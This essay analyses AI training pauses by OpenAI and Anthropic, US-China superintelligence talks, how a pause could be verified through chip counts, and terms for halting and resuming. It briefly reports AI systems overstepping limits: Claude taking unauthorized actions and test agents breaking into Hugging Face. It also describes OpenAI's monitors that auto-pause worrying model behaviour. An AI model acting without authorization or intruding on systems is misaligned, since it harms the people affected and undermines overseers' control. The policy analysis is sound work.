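*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause, and OpenAI gave the pause's length in a September post, "Path to Astra". Anthropic described its summer measures in an August post, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", and Axios covered them in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* raises doubt about whether OpenAI's September pause has ended.

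Neither company's position visibly suffered. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within weeks of its August pause, and demand was so heavy that it closed its $200 plan to new subscribers to save computing capacity. OpenAI's own assessment is that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

Amodei also wrote of "costly delays", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the November announcement. One morning's trading doesn't prove much about a company that had been listed for 11 days and had already fallen in value from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion. The rise does count against the idea that investors always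 react badly to a pause.

These cases are weaker evidence about longer pauses. The companies stopped only part of their work, and both slowed down in the same months, so neither worked at full speed while the other had slowed down. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be half the lead.

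The first three pauses were responses to accidents, so they don't show that a company would pause for safety before anything went wrong. The November delay is better evidence of that. Anthropic may extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei wants a law requiring perhaps 60 to 90 days.

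Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would then total 84 days at 14 days each, or 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days each, which is close to the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for. But researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait, so the actual delay would be shorter in both cases.

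### The White House and the talks with China

In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

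The US government refused to pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", and added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). This assumes a lost lead can't be recovered, which nobody has shown. Even if he is right, his argument rules out a unilateral pause long enough for China to overtake the US, but not a shorter one. It also doesn't count against a joint pause, unless China would refuse to join or would cheat.

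In late September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

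Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen on 19 November, so a leader-level exchange took place on time. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. The leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" but did not go into what superintelligence means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump announced the guardrails without saying what they would contain or when negotiations would start. Bessent was more specific on one point, saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

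Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either country develops AI. The United States also tightened its chip restrictions just before the summit. Tighter restrictions help a leader that wants to slow down alone, but they make a joint halt harder for the follower to accept, because it would be agreeing to stay behind while losing access to hardware. Trump and Xi will probably meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times.

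Researchers have gone further than the governments. "AI 2040", by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, would have the two countries delay together and open their research to each other. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, also outlines how threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation. Openness would make cheating easier to spot, and the threats would discourage it. But openness could also help a spy or show an attacker where to strike, and a mistaken accusation could start the conflict the agreement was supposed to prevent.

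Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who prefers pacing to pausing, starts with what the United States could do on its own. His approach is therefore easier to begin without China's consent, but it leaves the follower free to continue. The AI Futures Project's proposal is better suited to a lead that may soon compound, and Leicht's is better suited to one that depends on chips.

### What outsiders could check

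Chips are the easiest part of a pause to verify, because inspectors can count them and compare the number with sales and production records. Large data centres are also hard to hide, though satellites can't show what the chips inside are doing. Inspectors would probably need access to the site or its computing records to tell a large training run from ordinary customer use.

They would miss a lot even then. A researcher can improve an algorithm with small experiments, and stolen methods or distilled data take up little space. Measures of capability can also be hard to check. OpenAI proposes basing safety thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The published scores come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them,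 according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

A chip count has to be very thorough to be useful, because research speed falls more slowly than compute. Suppose both countries halt with the United States seven months ahead, but China secretly keeps using part of its research compute. With the square-root relationship implied by Parrack's estimate, the lead would last this long:

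| Share of research compute that China hides | Speed of the hidden project | Time until it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% of normal | 70 months |
| 10% | 32% | 22 months |
| 25% | 50% | 14 months |
| 50% | 71% | 10 months |

If research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.5, a project with a tenth of the chips would still run at about a third of normal speed. Hiding chips would be less useful if research depended more strongly on compute. With an exponent of 0.7, the same project would run at a fifth of normal speed and need 35 months to do seven months of normal work. Inspectors who found nine chips out of ten might therefore be good enough for a one-year halt, but not for a three-year one, and perhaps not for any halt close to a threshold where a few months could be decisive.

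Export controls complicate this. Chinese companies rent much of their AI compute from foreign-owned data centres, and American officials could in principle ask the owners how much those companies use. If the November rule pushes Chinese companies towards chips in China, the country will have less compute, but a larger share of it will be in data centres that only Chinese inspectors can enter.

### Terms to settle before anyone stops

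The parties should first agree on what has to stop. A ban on releases alone would not cover systems still in testing, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Amodei's proposed law also covers training and internal use, and would let regulators block both. The parties should also say whether AI may keep doing AI research, and whether they themselves may keep buying chips. If chip buying continues, everyone will restart with more compute than before.

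A pause requires laboratories to disclose the models they use internally, but not to publish them, since publication would help copiers. Outside evaluators could confirm what a laboratory has trained and how fast it is progressing without passing on its methods. The evaluators should report changes quickly, because a rival's sudden acceleration matters more than its exact score. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but a joint pause would need them in Chinese laboratories too.

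The conditions for resuming should combine a date with a test, because a laboratory can wait out a date without changing anything, while a test alone might never be passed or might let the laboratory declare that it has passed. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, it required each team to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. A pause between rivals needs similar criteria, but someone other than the laboratory should judge whether they have been met. A gradual restart would also prevent a burst of progress from chips that accumulated during the pause.

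Finally, the parties need to agree on how they will respond if one of them breaks the pause. Fortune (2026) describes a small internal version of this at OpenAI, where monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and to pause the activity automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Between countries, the simplest response is for the other side to resume development, which is more believable than a threat to bomb data centres.

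Resuming works only if the lead is longer than the time it takes to detect the breakout and restart. If detection takes three months and restarting takes one, a leader needs a lead of at least four months when its rival breaks out at full speed. A leader whose lead had shrunk to three months would restart a month behind. It could catch up while leads are brittle, but if the rival crossed the threshold in that month, restarting might no longer be enough.
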